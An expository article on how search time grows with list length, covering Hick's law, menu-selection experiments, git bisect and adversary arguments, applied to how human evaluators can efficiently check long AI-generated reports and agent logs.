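# Linear search and halving in the human evaluation of long AI outputs

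## Hick's law and how search time grows with the length of a list

In human evaluation of an AI output, a person, here called the evaluator, judges whether the output is correct and fit to use. The output may be a single paragraph, but it is often far longer, such as a report with several hundred factual claims, a proof, or an agent log (the record of an AI system's successive actions and messages during a task). AI systems write faster than people read, so evaluators need to know when they can soundly judge a long output without reading all of it.

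Search time depends partly on the output's layout, which is how it orders, groups, summarises or marks its items without changing their content. An item is any unit that the evaluator can check separately, such as a claim, a reasoning step, a log entry or a file. In a dictionary, a reader who can spell a word finds it among 50,000 alphabetical entries in about 16 looks, because each look rules out a large part of what remains. If the entries were in random order, the reader would have to check them one at a time and would go through about 25,000 on average.

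Alphabetical and shuffled lists do differ in this way, but Hick's law, a finding about how fast people react to signals, does not explain why. Writers on interface design often say it does, usually claiming that the law applies to the alphabetical list but not the shuffled one.

### Hick's and Hyman's experiments

By 1885, J. Merkel's work had shown that people react more slowly to a signal when more signals are possible. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick studied this effect again in 1952. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review of the law's use in human-computer interaction, describes his apparatus. Ten lamps stood in an irregular circle, and every five seconds a device lit one of them at random. The participant rested each finger on a telegraph key assigned to one lamp and had to press the key for the lamp that lit. Hick was the only participant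 in the first experiment. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, then varied the number of lamps in play from two to ten and discarded his wrong presses.

His reaction time rose with the number of lamps, but each further lamp added less than the one before. Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, give the relation in its common form:

T = a + b log₂(n + 1)

T is the reaction time and n is the number of equally likely signals. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to measurements. The constant a is the part of the time that does not depend on n, and b is the extra time per bit. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Hick added 1 to n because the participant also had to notice whether any lamp had lit. If b is 200 milliseconds, going from three lamps to seven adds 200 milliseconds to the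 reaction time, and so does going from seven to fifteen.

In a second experiment, Hick and another trained participant let themselves make errors. A wrong press means less information has passed from lamp to key. Hick used the errors to calculate how many equally likely lamps the participants had in effect distinguished, put that number in place of n, and found that the formula still fitted. He concluded that people take in information at a constant average rate.

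The American psychologist Ray Hyman tested that idea in 1953 with lights that participants had to name aloud. He changed the uncertainty in three ways: by using more or fewer lights, by making some light up more often than others, and by introducing rules about which light followed which. For signals with unequal probabilities pᵢ the formula becomes:

T = a + bH, where H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely lights give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them comes on nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and the formula predicts a faster average reaction although there are still two lights. Hyman proposed that reaction time increases linearly with entropy from 0 to 3 bits.

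### The limits of the law

Later experiments narrowed the claim. As Liu and colleagues restate it, reaction time in a simple task grows linearly with entropy between about 1 and 4 bits (2 to 16 equally likely signals). Above that range the formula usually predicts times that are too long, since reactions seldom take more than a second however many signals are possible. The upper limit depends on the task, and in one word-naming experiment the relationship stayed linear up to about 10 bits.

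The slope b varies even more. Hick's lamps and keys gave about 200 milliseconds per bit, but a natural match between signal and response can bring the slope close to zero. This happened when participants rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed, and when they read numerals aloud. Long practice also lowers the slope. After six months of practice on a key-pressing task, one participant could choose among ten keys as fast as between two. In another study, two months of practice cut the slope from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. A third study found almost no difference in reaction time between 31 and 1,023 possible signals after more than 75,000 trials.

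Liu and colleagues also reanalysed data from two studies in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen. Selection time rose by between 4 and 32 milliseconds per bit. At 4 milliseconds per bit, choosing among sixteen commands takes 12 milliseconds longer than choosing between two, a difference too small to matter to designers.

Hick's law does not hold for some responses. People name familiar things about equally fast regardless of how many possibilities there are. Kveraga, Boucher and Hughes (2002), in *Saccades operate in violation of Hick's law*, found that the number of possible targets did not affect how soon people's eyes jumped to one, although key presses and deliberate glances away from the target followed the law.

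In all of these tasks, one signal appeared and the participant already knew which response belonged to it, so they did not have to search through any material. An evaluator with a 60-page report has all the material from the start, but must find the part that matters, perhaps without knowing whether it exists.

### Linear search and halving

In a linear search, the searcher examines items one by one until they find the target or reach the end of the list. If the list contains one target, equally likely to be at any of n positions, the average number of checks is (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2. If there is no target, the search takes all n checks, because the target could have been the last item. An evaluator searching for errors in an output that has none therefore has to check every item.

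The more errors an output contains, the sooner an evaluator is likely to find the first one. If k errors are scattered at random among n claims, finding the first takes (n + 1)/(k + 1) checks on average, or about 51 checks for four errors among 256 claims. This shortens the search for an evaluator who will reject the output at the first error, but one who has to find every error must still read all 256 claims.

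In halving, the searcher looks at the middle item of an ordered list, learns which half could hold the target, drops the other half and repeats. Sixteen candidates become eight, then four, then two, then one, so four checks are enough. A list of n items takes about log₂ n checks, and doubling the list adds only one. Showing that the target is missing takes no more checks than finding it, because the search ends at the one place where the target would have to be.

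| Items | Linear search, target present (average) | Linear search, target absent | Halving (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 256 | 128.5 | 256 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 2,048.5 | 4,096 | 12 |

The choice between linear search and halving hardly matters for short lists, but for long ones it decides whether a person can do the job at all. If each check takes half a minute, a linear search through 4,096 log entries takes about 17 hours on average and 34 hours when there is nothing to find, while halving takes twelve checks, or six minutes. This comparison assumes that a check takes the same time under both methods. Checks may take longer with halving, since the evaluator may have to read a good deal around the middle item to decide which half to drop. The number of decisions is therefore a separate quantity from the total amount of text the evaluator must read.

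Halving also needs a list that is already sorted. For a person with a single question, sorting 4,096 entries by hand would take longer than reading them all. An AI system that produces the list can also sort it, which is the main reason to hope that better layouts could save evaluators time.

Some tasks take time that grows faster than in a linear search. Liu and colleagues point out that if a person has to compare items in pairs, the time probably grows with the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. An evaluator checking a report of 256 claims for contradictions between any two of them would have 32,640 pairs to consider.

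### Why fast lookup is not a case of Hick's law

In the usual account of Hick's law in design, the law applies when a user looks for a command by name in an alphabetical menu, because the user can keep subdividing the list, which takes logarithmic time. On the same account, it does not apply to a shuffled menu, because the user must read the entries one after another, which takes linear time.

Liu and colleagues accept that search times grow logarithmically in some ordered lists and hierarchies, as experiments with menus have found, but they object to treating Hick's law as the cause. Any divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each step discards a fixed share of the remaining candidates, needs a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Hick measured the delay before a trained response to a single signal, which is a different phenomenon even though the same function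 fits both sets of times.

At Hick's 200 milliseconds per bit, the formula would predict about 2.4 seconds, plus the constant a, for finding one entry among 4,096. No one can look up a log entry that fast by reading, even in a sorted log, because each of the twelve steps involves finding a place in the text and understanding what it says. Practice and a natural match between signal and response flatten Hick's slope, but practice does not enable a reader to search a shuffled list by halving.

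Hick's law also doesn't support the design advice that people most often draw from it, which is to show fewer choices at once and sort them into categories. Liu and colleagues apply the simpler form of the formula, without the added 1, to a website with 32 items. With everything on one page, the predicted time is a + 5b. If the items are spread at random over four pages of eight, it is 2.5a + 7.5b, because the visitor goes through two and a half pages on average. If each of the four pages holds one category, it is 2a + 5b, for one choice among four categories and then one among eight items. The single page therefore has the shortest predicted time. Categories do help in practice, because real searching takes longer than the logarithm predicts. A reader who would otherwise have to inspect 32 items one by one saves a lot of time by skipping 24 of them, and Hick's formula has no term for skipped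 items.

### Did Hick's participants halve the choices?

The confusion goes back to Hick himself, who suggested that people might reach the right key through a series of decisions, each of which narrows the set of candidates. If each decision halved the set, sixteen lamps would need four decisions, and reaction time would grow with the logarithm of the number of lamps. If he was right, reacting to a lamp would have the same structure as looking up a word.

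Hick's data cannot establish that people choose by repeated halving. Each trial measured only the total time between the lamp lighting and the key press, which could have been spent on four decisions in a row or on one continuous process. In *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff*, Usher, Olami and McClelland (2002) note that the step-by-step interpretation later drew severe criticism, above all from the psychologist Donald Laming, and they offer an explanation that does not involve halving.

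In the model, every possible response has its own counter, and all the counters run at the same time. The counter for the correct response tends to climb, while the others drift up and down randomly. The first counter to reach a threshold triggers its response. More alternatives mean more wrong counters, and so a greater chance that one of them reaches the threshold first. To stay accurate, a participant must raise the threshold, which then takes longer to reach. The chance that any particular wrong counter gets there first falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so a threshold that grows with the logarithm of n is enough to offset the extra counters. With a threshold of 2.4 + 2 log₂ n, the model's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of 96% for every n from 2 to 10. Assuming steady accuracy suits Hick's procedure, because he reported times only from blocks of trials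 that followed an error-free block.

A recent model produces the same curve from images. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) simulated neurons that fire in response to handwritten digits. A decoder updates the probability of each digit as the spikes come in and answers once its uncertainty drops below a fixed level. When they trained decoders to tell apart larger sets of digits, the average response time rose roughly with the logarithm of the set's size. They had not fitted the model to human reaction times, and it does not set aside half of the digits at any stage.

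Memory may contribute as well. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* reports an experiment in which participants identified colours and shapes from sets of four or six. Some items appeared equally often and equally recently in both set sizes, yet participants took 52 milliseconds longer to identify them in the larger set. The paper suggests that other learned pairings of signal and response compete with the right one during recall.

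A logarithmic curve is not evidence that people halve a set of signals, because quite different processes produce the same curve. People may still halve in some cases, but the results on practice count against halving as the general mechanism. Halving would take twice as many steps for 1,023 signals as for 31 (ten instead of five), yet highly practised participants hardly slowed down.

Evaluators therefore cannot count on a general human ability to narrow down a long list quickly. Thelengths of their searches depend on whether the order of the items lets them halve the list for the question they are asking. Suppose an AI system has written an alphabetical glossary of 256 terms. An evaluator can find out whether it defines a certain term in about eight looks. Checking whether any of the definitions is wrong requires reading all 256, because alphabetical order does not show where the errors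 are.

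## What experiments with menus found for shuffled, alphabetical and grouped lists

Most measurements of how people search a list come from experiments with computer menus. Software can show the same words in random, alphabetical or grouped order and record how long a person takes to click the right one, so experimenters can measure the effect of the order.

### Short menus in three orders

Bailly, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2014), in *Model of Visual Search and Selection Time in Linear Menus*, collected 39,564 selections from 21 people. On each trial, a word appeared above a button. Pressing the button hid the word and opened a menu of 8, 12 or 16 items, and the participant had to click the same word as fast as possible. The items were in random order, alphabetical order, or groups of four related words separated by lines. An eye tracker recorded the participant's gaze 50 times a second.

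Participants found words faster in alphabetical and grouped menus than in shuffled ones. With repeated use, this advantage shrank in the menus of 12 and 16 items. At first, words far down a menu took longer to select than words near the top. By the end, position mattered much less, probably because participants had learned where the words were.

Practice of this kind depends on the words staying in the same place. In *Split Menus*, Sears and Shneiderman (1994) describe a 1987 experiment by B. L. Somberg in which some menus rearranged their items between selections and others did not. Alphabetical menus, whose items moved, were among the fastest at first, but menus with fixed positions overtook them with practice. An evaluator usually reads a given AI output only once, so the early trials in these experiments are a better guide to evaluation than the late ones.

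Bailly and colleagues explain their data on alphabetical menus without assuming that people search by halving. Their model combines two ways of looking, then adds the time to point at the word. In serial search, the reader goes down the menu from the top and stops at the target. In directed search, the reader jumps to where the target seems likely to be, and the glances scatter around it in a bell curve that is wider for longer menus. With separate constants for each order, the model matched the pattern of glances equally well in alphabetical and shuffled menus (R² = 0.90 for both, where 1 is a perfect fit). By the model's estimate, someone new to a menu spends about 45 milliseconds per item on the pass from the top in a shuffled menu, 34 in an alphabetical one and 25 in a grouped one, averaged over the items they read and the items they skip.

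Alphabetical order thus seems to have helped people skip items and jump ahead. Someone looking for "window" can go straight to the bottom of the menu without checking the middle first. This may be the only way that ordering a list of 16 items can help.

Each block of trials also included a word that was missing from the menu, and participants had to press the space bar when they noticed this. They were very slow at first, especially with menus of 12 and 16 items, as one would expect if people read to the end before giving up. After practice they became very quick, presumably because they then knew what each menu contained.

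In principle, alphabetical order should speed up these decisions from the start, because a reader only has to check where the word would be. The experiment doesn't show whether it does. In Bailly and colleagues' model, the search time for a missing word is the same in all three orders, because they assume that people read every item. Their plot breaks down the measured times by menu length but not by order. This gap matters for evaluation because "nothing is missing" and "nothing is wrong" are among the conclusions that evaluators most often need to reach.

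### Familiar items and Fitts's law

Sears and Shneiderman tested split menus, which put the few items that people choose most often at the top and the rest below, with both parts in alphabetical order. They spent four weeks recording how 17 users chose fonts from ordinary alphabetical menus on computers at the University of Maryland and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, then installed split menus. Average selection time fell by 17% at NASA, and at the university it fell by 27% in one word processor and 58% in the other. All the users had the alphabetical menus first, so other changes over those weeks could explain part of the improvement, but many of them had used the old menus for years and had little left to learn about them.

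In a laboratory experiment, 36 people selected words from menus of 15. When the three most frequent words came near the end of the alphabetical menu, participants ended the experiment taking 1.43 seconds per selection with split menus and 1.67 with alphabetical ones. When the frequent words were already near the top, splitting the menu gained nothing. In that case, a menu sorted entirely by frequency was slower than the alphabetical one, at 1.55 seconds against 1.38, and participants liked it least of the three because its order looked random to them.

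Their complaint was reasonable, because a sort key (the property a list is ordered by) helps readers rule out items only if they know where the target falls in that order. Hardly anyone knows whether they have selected "river" more often than "milk", though anyone can tell which comes first alphabetically.

Sears and Shneiderman also fitted formulas to the times from the alphabetical menus. T is the selection time in seconds and L is the item's position, counted from the top:

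Frequent items: T = 0.948 + 0.199 log₂ L

Infrequent items: T = 1.339 + 0.042 L

The logarithmic formula accounted for 96% of the variation in the average times for frequent items, and the linear one for 76% of the variation for infrequent items. Sears and Shneiderman explain the logarithm by saying that people know where a frequent item is and only have to move the mouse there. By Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, the time to hit a target grows with the logarithm of its distance divided by its width. Halving would also produce logarithmic times, and Sears and Shneiderman mention it as a common rationale for logarithmic models of menus. For unfamiliar items, people read down the menu with the cursor, so their time grows linearly.

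The explanation is plausible, but the data do not show that it is better than the alternatives. Sears and Shneiderman compared their pair of formulas with four others, such as a straight line for all items or a logarithm for all items, and found that none fit the times significantly better than the rest. A shallow curve and a straight line are hard to tell apart over 15 positions.

### Narrowing down 4,096 words

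Longer lists make it easier to tell the two kinds of growth apart. In *Selection from Alphabetic and Numeric Menu Trees Using a Touch Screen*, Landauer and Nachbar (1985) had people find one item among 4,096 whole numbers or alphabetically ordered words. Norman (1991) describes the procedure in *The Psychology of Menu Selection*. Eight participants saw a goal word or number, then a screen of coloured stripes. Each stripe stood for one range of the list and showed the first and last entry in that range. Participants touched the stripe whose range contained the goal, and the next screen divided that range in the same way, until the items themselves appeared. Depending on the condition, each screen offered 2, 4, 8 or 16 alternatives, so reaching the goal took 12, 6, 4 or 3 screens.

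The average time per screen fitted a logarithm:

T = k + c log b

Here b is the number of alternatives on the screen, k is a fixed cost per screen and c sets how much each doubling of the alternatives adds. With logarithms to base 2, a search through 4,096 items takes 12/log₂ b screens, so the total time is:

(12/log₂ b)(k + c log₂ b) = 12c + 12k/log₂ b

The comparisons take 12c in total however many alternatives each screen offers, but the fixed time falls from 12k with two alternatives per screen to 3k with sixteen. The measured times fit this pattern, with participants reaching the goal sooner when each screen offered more alternatives. Strict halving was the slowest of the four arrangements because it required the most separate steps.

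In this experiment, the software chose where to divide the list, displayed the boundaries, kept track of what the participant had already ruled out, and did not let anyone continue from a wrong choice. A person who halves a sorted list without such help has to do all of this alone and can lose the target through one mistaken comparison. The result therefore shows that people can follow a good subdivision quickly, but not whether they would create one themselves.

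Pointing also contributed to the logarithm, because the stripes became narrower as their number grew, and narrower targets take longer to touch. The formula's constant c covers both deciding and pointing, so the fit alone cannot separate them. Participants slowed down slightly as the ranges became narrower, since it is harder to place a word between two similar words than between two distant ones. They were much faster on the last screen, where they only had to recognise the goal. An evaluator who halves a long document should expect a stronger version of this pattern, with the hardest comparisons close to the target.

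### Few levels or many

Landauer and Nachbar's result is relevant to an old dispute in interface design over whether to split a large set of options into many short menus or a few long ones. Designers call the number of options on a screen the menu's breadth and the number of successive screens its depth. Early guidelines favoured narrow, deep menus, partly because screens were small and slow.

The answer depends on how people read each screen. Norman sets out a model that Lee and MacGregor published in 1985, in which people read the options one by one. If a person reads all b options at t seconds each, and each screen costs a further s seconds for pressing a key and waiting, the total time for N items is:

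(log N/log b)(bt + s)

Longer menus mean fewer screens but more reading on each, so an intermediate number of options per screen is best. When s is 1.5 seconds, the best number is about four for a reader who takes a second per option and about seven for one who takes a quarter of a second.

The table applies the fast reader's figures to 4,096 items. The last column replaces linear reading time with a logarithmic choice time, which grows by an assumed quarter of a second each time the number of options doubles, plus the same 1.5 seconds per screen.

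| Options per screen | Screens | Total time, linear reading (seconds) | Total time, logarithmic choice (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 16 | 3 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 2 | 35 | 6 |

Two options per screen is a poor choice whether a person must read everything or can use the order. Beyond eight, adding more options per screen helps a person who can use the order but hurts one who must read everything. The fixed time each screen takes also matters. Dix (2010), in *Menu breadth*, calculates that when web pages take several seconds to load, around 60 options per page can be best even with linear reading.

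Experiments with meaningful categories at first seemed to favour menus with an intermediate number of levels. In 1981 Miller arranged 64 words in four ways: six levels of two options, three levels of four, two levels of eight, or all 64 on one screen. Participants had studied the arrangement beforehand. Norman reports that they took about 1 second per choice with two or four options, 1.3 seconds with eight and 5.3 seconds with 64. The two middle arrangements were therefore about twice as fast overall as the other two. Two levels of eight also led to the fewest errors, under 1%, compared with 7.6% for six levels of two.

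Miller's experiment was biased against the single screen, however, because that screen mixed words from four categories in each column, while the other arrangements kept related words together. Participants using the single screen therefore had to search a nearly random list. Snowberry, Parkinson and Sisson repeated the experiment in 1983 with random and grouped versions of the 64-word screen. The random version was again much slower than two levels of eight, while the grouped version was slightly faster. Miller had in effect measured the delay caused by shuffling the words and attributed it to the number of words on the screen.

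Later studies also found that deep menus slowed people down. In 1984, Kiger had 22 people search five menu arrangements of 64 services. The arrangement with six levels of two choices each was the slowest, produced the most errors and proved hardest to use. In 1986, Schultz and Curran compared a one-page menu with the same functions spread over three pages. Searches took an average of 16.4 seconds with one page and 24.0 seconds with three, excluding computer delays. In their experiment, too, order mattered most at the start. Paged menus in random order were particularly slow in the first block of trials, but with practice random menus became at least as fast as alphabetical ones.

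Norman concludes from these studies that designers should make menus as broad as practical when the options have a natural sequence, such as numbers, months or alphabetical names. Without such a sequence, people may read item by item, and shorter menus or visible groups serve them better. Whether the people in each experiment could predict where an item would be explains much of the conflict between linear and logarithmic findings.

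### Why grouping saves reading

In the example of a website with 32 items that Liu and colleagues worked through, the logarithmic formula favoured a single page over four pages, whether or not each page held one category. The ranking changes if visitors read item by item. Suppose that opening a page costs a and reading an item costs r, and that visitors stop when they find what they want:

- On a single page, they read 16.5 items on average, which takes a + 16.5r.
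- With four categories of eight, they read 2.5 category names and then 4.5 items on average, which takes 2a + 7r.
- With four arbitrary pages of eight, they still read 16.5 items on average and open 2.5 pages, which takes 2.5a + 16.5r.

Categories are faster whenever opening one more page takes less time than reading 9.5 items. The arbitrary pages don't reduce the reading, because the visitor can't tell which ones to skip.

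Liu and colleagues give the general condition for categories to save time. If f(n) is the time to choose among n items, x categories of y items each are faster than a single list when f(x) + f(y) is less than f(xy). For a pure logarithm the two are equal, since log x + log y = log xy, so categories gain nothing and any fixed time added per page makes them slower. If time grows faster than the logarithm, categories save time once the set is large enough for the saving to exceed that fixed time. Liu and colleagues expect time to grow faster than the logarithm in almost every practical task, so they recommend dividing items into categories wherever categories exist.

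A menu can also group its items on a single page. Paap and Roske-Hofstrand, whose 1986 model Norman also describes, consider one screen of b items in g labelled groups. A reader who finds the right label and then searches only that group reads (g + 1)/2 + (b/g + 1)/2 entries on average. For 64 items in eight groups that is 9 entries, compared with 32.5 in an undivided list. The reader does not have to open another page, which fits Snowberry and colleagues' finding that a grouped screen of 64 words slightly outperformed two levels of eight.

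The same mathematics suggests that even arbitrary groups help when a person has to compare items in pairs. There are 496 pairs among 32 items, but only 112 within four sets of eight. Some tasks, however, also require comparisons across sets. An evaluator who looked for contradictions in a report by comparing claims only within each set would never examine the other 384 pairs, and would miss any contradictions among them.

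All these calculations also assume that the reader picks the right group. Dix repeats an example from Landauer and Nachbar, in which people usually find a US state faster in one list of all 50 than in a few categories, because with categories they would have to work out which one holds the state they want. Norman cites a 1982 review of studies by Tombaugh and McEwen, which found that people looking for information through menus often chose options that led away from it and gave up in a high proportion of searches. Besides taking time to read, a misleading label may therefore lead the reader to rule out the group that contains the target.

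### Searching for a name and searching for a purpose

Labels matter most when people do not know the name of what they want. In one experiment, people searched a database of 256 gifts for either a named gift or one that would suit a described situation. The menus always had four levels, but the number of options at each level varied. This arrangement made little difference to search time for named gifts, but it mattered a great deal for gifts that had to suit a situation, which also took longer to find. In these searches, menus with eight options on the last level (8, 2, 2, 8 or 2, 2, 8, 8) were faster than menus with four options throughout, and menus that ended with two options were slower. This may be because people looking for something suitable need to compare actual gifts, and a last screen with eight gifts lets them do so without going back.

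That task is closer to evaluation than the others, but still far from it. In most of these experiments, people looked for a short label whose exact wording they knew, and only one item was correct. An evaluator looking for where a report deals with requirement 47 is in much the same position, but one checking the report for false claims has no wording to match. There may be several false claims or none, and the evaluator has to understand each claim, and perhaps check it against a source, to decide whether it is false.

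## First step: work out what the evaluator is looking for and whether halving can find it

Some questions about a report are quick to answer and others about the same report are slow, so before anyone chooses a layout, the evaluator has to decide what to look for and work out whether halving can find it.

### Four conditions for halving

Suppose an AI agent makes 16 edits to a budget spreadsheet and saves a numbered copy after each one. The grand total was right before the first edit and is wrong after the last. The evaluator opens copy 8. If the total there is right, one of edits 9 to 16 broke it, and if it is wrong, one of edits 1 to 8 did. Checking three more copies, halving the range each time, narrows the search to a single edit.

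The method depends on four conditions:

- The evaluator can recognise the target. Here they know the correct total, so they can tell a good copy from a bad one.
- The evaluator knows the sort key. The numbers on the copies give the order of the edits.
- The evaluator has a reliable midpoint test, which is a check at one place in a sequence that shows on which side of it the target lies. Here they compare the copy's total with the correct one.
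- The sequence meets the single-boundary condition: everything before some point passes the midpoint test and everything after it fails. In the example, the total stays wrong once an edit has broken it.

An evaluator who does not know the correct total learns nothing from opening copy 8. Many real instructions create the same problem. An evaluator asked to "check whether the report is misleading" first has to turn that into something they could recognise at a particular place in the report, such as a figure that differs from its source.

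If the copies had random names and no dates, the evaluator could open all 16, separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and still not know which wrong one came first. Sorting the copies by a key the evaluator cannot use is no better than leaving them unsorted, as with the menus that Sears and Shneiderman sorted by frequency.

An unreliable test does more harm in halving than in a linear search. In a linear search, a misjudgement affects only one item, but in halving it throws away the half that contains the target. If each judgement is right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 66% for four judgements, 43% for eight and 28% for twelve. Replacing each judgement with the majority of three raises the figure for eight to 80%, but only if the mistakes are independent. A person who misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again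 ten minutes later. Programmers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same version of a program (*Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, 2023).

A quick safeguard against a misjudgement is to look again at the last copy that passed and the first that failed. Suppose edit 5 broke the total, but the evaluator misreads copy 8 as correct. Copies 12, 10 and 9 then all turn out wrong, and the evaluator blames edit 9. A single misjudgement always ends the search right next to the misjudged copy, so rechecking copies 8 and 9 gives the evaluator a chance to catch it.

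The single-boundary condition fails if an error disappears and comes back. Suppose edit 5 breaks the total, edit 7 happens to restore it and edit 14 breaks it again. The evaluator opens copies 8, 12, 14 and 13, finds only copy 14 wrong, and blames edit 14. Edit 14 did break the total, but the evaluator never learns that edit 5 did too. Halving between a good start and a bad end always finds a point where right turns to wrong, but that point is certain to be the first one only if there is a single boundary.

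Many outputs have no boundary. A false date in the fifth paragraph of a report does not make the eighth paragraph false, so an evaluator who reads the eighth learns nothing about the fifth.

In an alphabetical list, the order creates the boundary. Someone looking up "river" checks whether the headword at the midpoint comes before "river", and the answer is yes up to one place in the list and no from there on. A chain of steps has such a boundary only if an error, once made, carries through to every later step.

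### How programmers search a version history

Programmers use halving to find out which change to a program introduced a bug. Git, a widely used program that stores the successive versions of a software project, has a command for this called bisect. Couder (2009) describes how it works in *Fighting regressions with git bisect*. The user names one version that works and one that does not. Git picks a version in between, the user tests it and reports the result, and Git picks the next. In Couder's example, from the Linux kernel, Git estimates at the start that the search will take about 14 steps. The first test leaves 10,928 versions to search, and the second leaves 5,480. A script can do the testing, so that the search needs no person. Ingo Molnar, one of the kernel's developers, reported using the command about once a day.

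Couder's account of where to split the history assumes that one version is the first bad one, that all the versions descending from it are bad, and that all the others are good. He notes that a real history may contain more than one first bad version. Some versions also can't be tested, for instance because they don't compile. The user can skip them, but if the bug entered during a run of untestable versions, the search ends with a list of possible first bad versions, four in one of Couder's examples. An evaluator would face the same difficulty with an agent log that has no saved results for part of the task.

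Version histories branch and merge, so they have no obvious middle. For each candidate version, Git counts that version and all the candidates that led up to it. If that count is X and there are N candidates in all, Git tests the version for which the smaller of X and N − X is largest. The same rule works for an argument with several lines of reasoning. Suppose one line has three steps and another has two, and they join in three final steps. The best place to test is the third step of the first line, because it divides the eight steps into three and five. If the result at that step is wrong, the error is in one of the three steps that produced it.

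Splitting the steps into equal halves makes sense when every step is equally likely to be at fault. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a tool that uses records of a project's earlier bugs to estimate where a new one probably entered, then splits the history so that each side has about half the probability. In tests on three large software systems, it needed 25.75% fewer steps than ordinary bisection on average and did better in 91.26% of cases. An evaluator who knows that an agent tends to go wrong late in long tasks can likewise start testing nearer the end.

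Halving can locate an error after someone has noticed its effect, but it is a poor way to find out whether there are any errors. Git cannot start halving without a version that the user knows to be bad, and an evaluator likewise needs a known bad result. In the spreadsheet, a correct grand total after edit 16 would not show that all 16 edits were right, because two mistakes might cancel out, or a mistake might be in a cell that the total leaves out.

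### How the work grows for different questions

The table sorts common evaluation questions by how the number of checks grows with the number of items, n.

| Question | Growth | Checks for 240 items | Checks for 480 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is a known item? | log₂ n in a list with a sort key the evaluator knows, otherwise up to n | 8 (otherwise up to 240) | 9 (otherwise up to 480) |
| Which step went wrong first? | log₂ n under the single-boundary condition, otherwise up to n | 8 (otherwise up to 240) | 9 (otherwise up to 480) |
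| Is any of these independent claims false? | n, if none is | 240 | 480 |
| Do any two claims contradict each other? | n(n − 1)/2 pairs, if none do | 28,680 | 114,960 |
| What share of the claims is false? | Nearly independent of n | Depends on the precision wanted | About the same |

One output usually raises several of these questions. Suppose an agent has spent a night reorganising a company's files. An evaluator can look up whether it touched the payroll folder, which is quick if the log is sorted by folder. To find which action broke the backup script, the evaluator searches for the first wrong step. To find out whether the agent did anything it should not have done, the evaluator has to read every entry in the log, even if it is sorted by folder or time. "Was the agent's work acceptable?" combines all three questions, and an evaluator who doesn't separate them may do the two quick searches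 and wrongly think they have covered the third.

Lookups save time only when there are few of them. If an evaluator looks up each of 40 requirements separately in a report of 240 claims, that takes about 320 looks, which is more than one per claim. Reading the report once with the list of requirements at hand may well be faster.

The figure for contradictions is also a minimum, because three claims can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. A report might place meeting A before meeting B, B before C, and C before A. There are 2,275,280 sets of three among 240 claims.

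Estimating an error rate is the one task in the table that length hardly affects, because a random sample of a given size gives about as precise an estimate for a long report as for a short one. But an evaluator may be confident that fewer than 3% of the claims are false and still not know which ones.

### Why a clean list takes n checks

If checking one claim gives no information about the others, no procedure can certify that all n claims in a report are true with fewer than n checks, so the linear growth is unavoidable. Suppose an evaluator checks all but one of the claims, finds them true, and declares the report free of errors. The checks would have come out the same whether the remaining claim was true or false. The evaluator would therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and it would be wrong if the claim was false. This holds whichever claim the evaluator leaves out and in whatever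 order they check the rest, even if they use earlier results to choose the next claim.

The computer scientist Jeff Erickson proves the same result for a row of n bits in his lecture notes *Adversary Arguments*, where the question is whether any bit is a 1. He presents it as a game against a cheating dealer, who decides what is on a card only when the player turns it over. As long as one card is face down, the dealer can contradict whatever the player announces.

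The proof applies when the evaluator needs certainty. If exactly one of 240 claims is false, an evaluator who checks 180 of them at random has a 75% chance of checking the false one, which may be good enough for some purposes.

The proof also assumes that the claims are independent, and real claims often are not. If a program computed a report's 40 growth rates from one table with one formula, the evaluator can check the table and the formula instead of the 40 results. This reduces n, but each remaining independent claim still needs its own check.

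Halving would work on independent claims if one test could cover many of them. *Multi-level analysis of compiler induced variability and performance tradeoffs* (2018) describes a search of this kind for the parts of a program whose results change depending on which compiler translates them into machine instructions. The test runs on a whole set of parts, and a positive result means that at least one of them is responsible. The search then splits the set and tests again. Finding one culprit among 240 parts this way takes about eight tests. Finding k culprits among n parts takes roughly k log₂ n tests, so finding 40 among 240 could take about 320, more than the 240 needed to test each part separately. In the paper's small illustration, a linear search would have taken fewer tests.

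People rarely have a test like this for prose. To find out whether 120 claims contain an error, they have to check each one. Sums are an exception, because an evaluator who has the correct subtotals from another source can check a whole column of figures with one comparison, as long as the errors don't cancel out.

### The reading cost

Whether halving saves time depends on the reading cost, which is the total amount of text that the evaluator has to read.

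When every midpoint test has the same cost c, halving costs c log₂ n in total. The spreadsheet is such a case, since opening copy 8 and looking at one cell takes the same time whether there are 16 copies or 16,000. Arguments in prose are different. To judge whether the reasoning is still sound halfway through, the evaluator may have to read a good deal of it. Suppose they read the whole remaining stretch at every step. They read n items, then n/2, then n/4, and so on:

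n + n/2 + n/4 + n/8 + … = 2n

In the sum n + n/2 + n/4 + …, each term after the first covers half of the remaining distance to 2n, so the total approaches but never exceeds 2n, about twice as much as reading the text once. An evaluator who reads only to the midpoint of each stretch reads n/2 + n/4 + n/8 + …, which approaches n. That is about as much as one full pass, and more than reading from the start and stopping at the first error, which takes about n/2 on average if the error is equally likely to be anywhere.

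Here are the times for a report of 240 claims, at 30 seconds per claim and with a single error:

| Procedure | Claims read (about) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 240 | 2 hours |
| Read from the start and stop at the error | 120 on average | 1 hour |
| Halving, reading one claim per test | 8 | 4 minutes |
| Halving, reading up to the midpoint each time | 240 | 2 hours |
| Halving, reading the whole remaining stretch each time | 480 | 4 hours |

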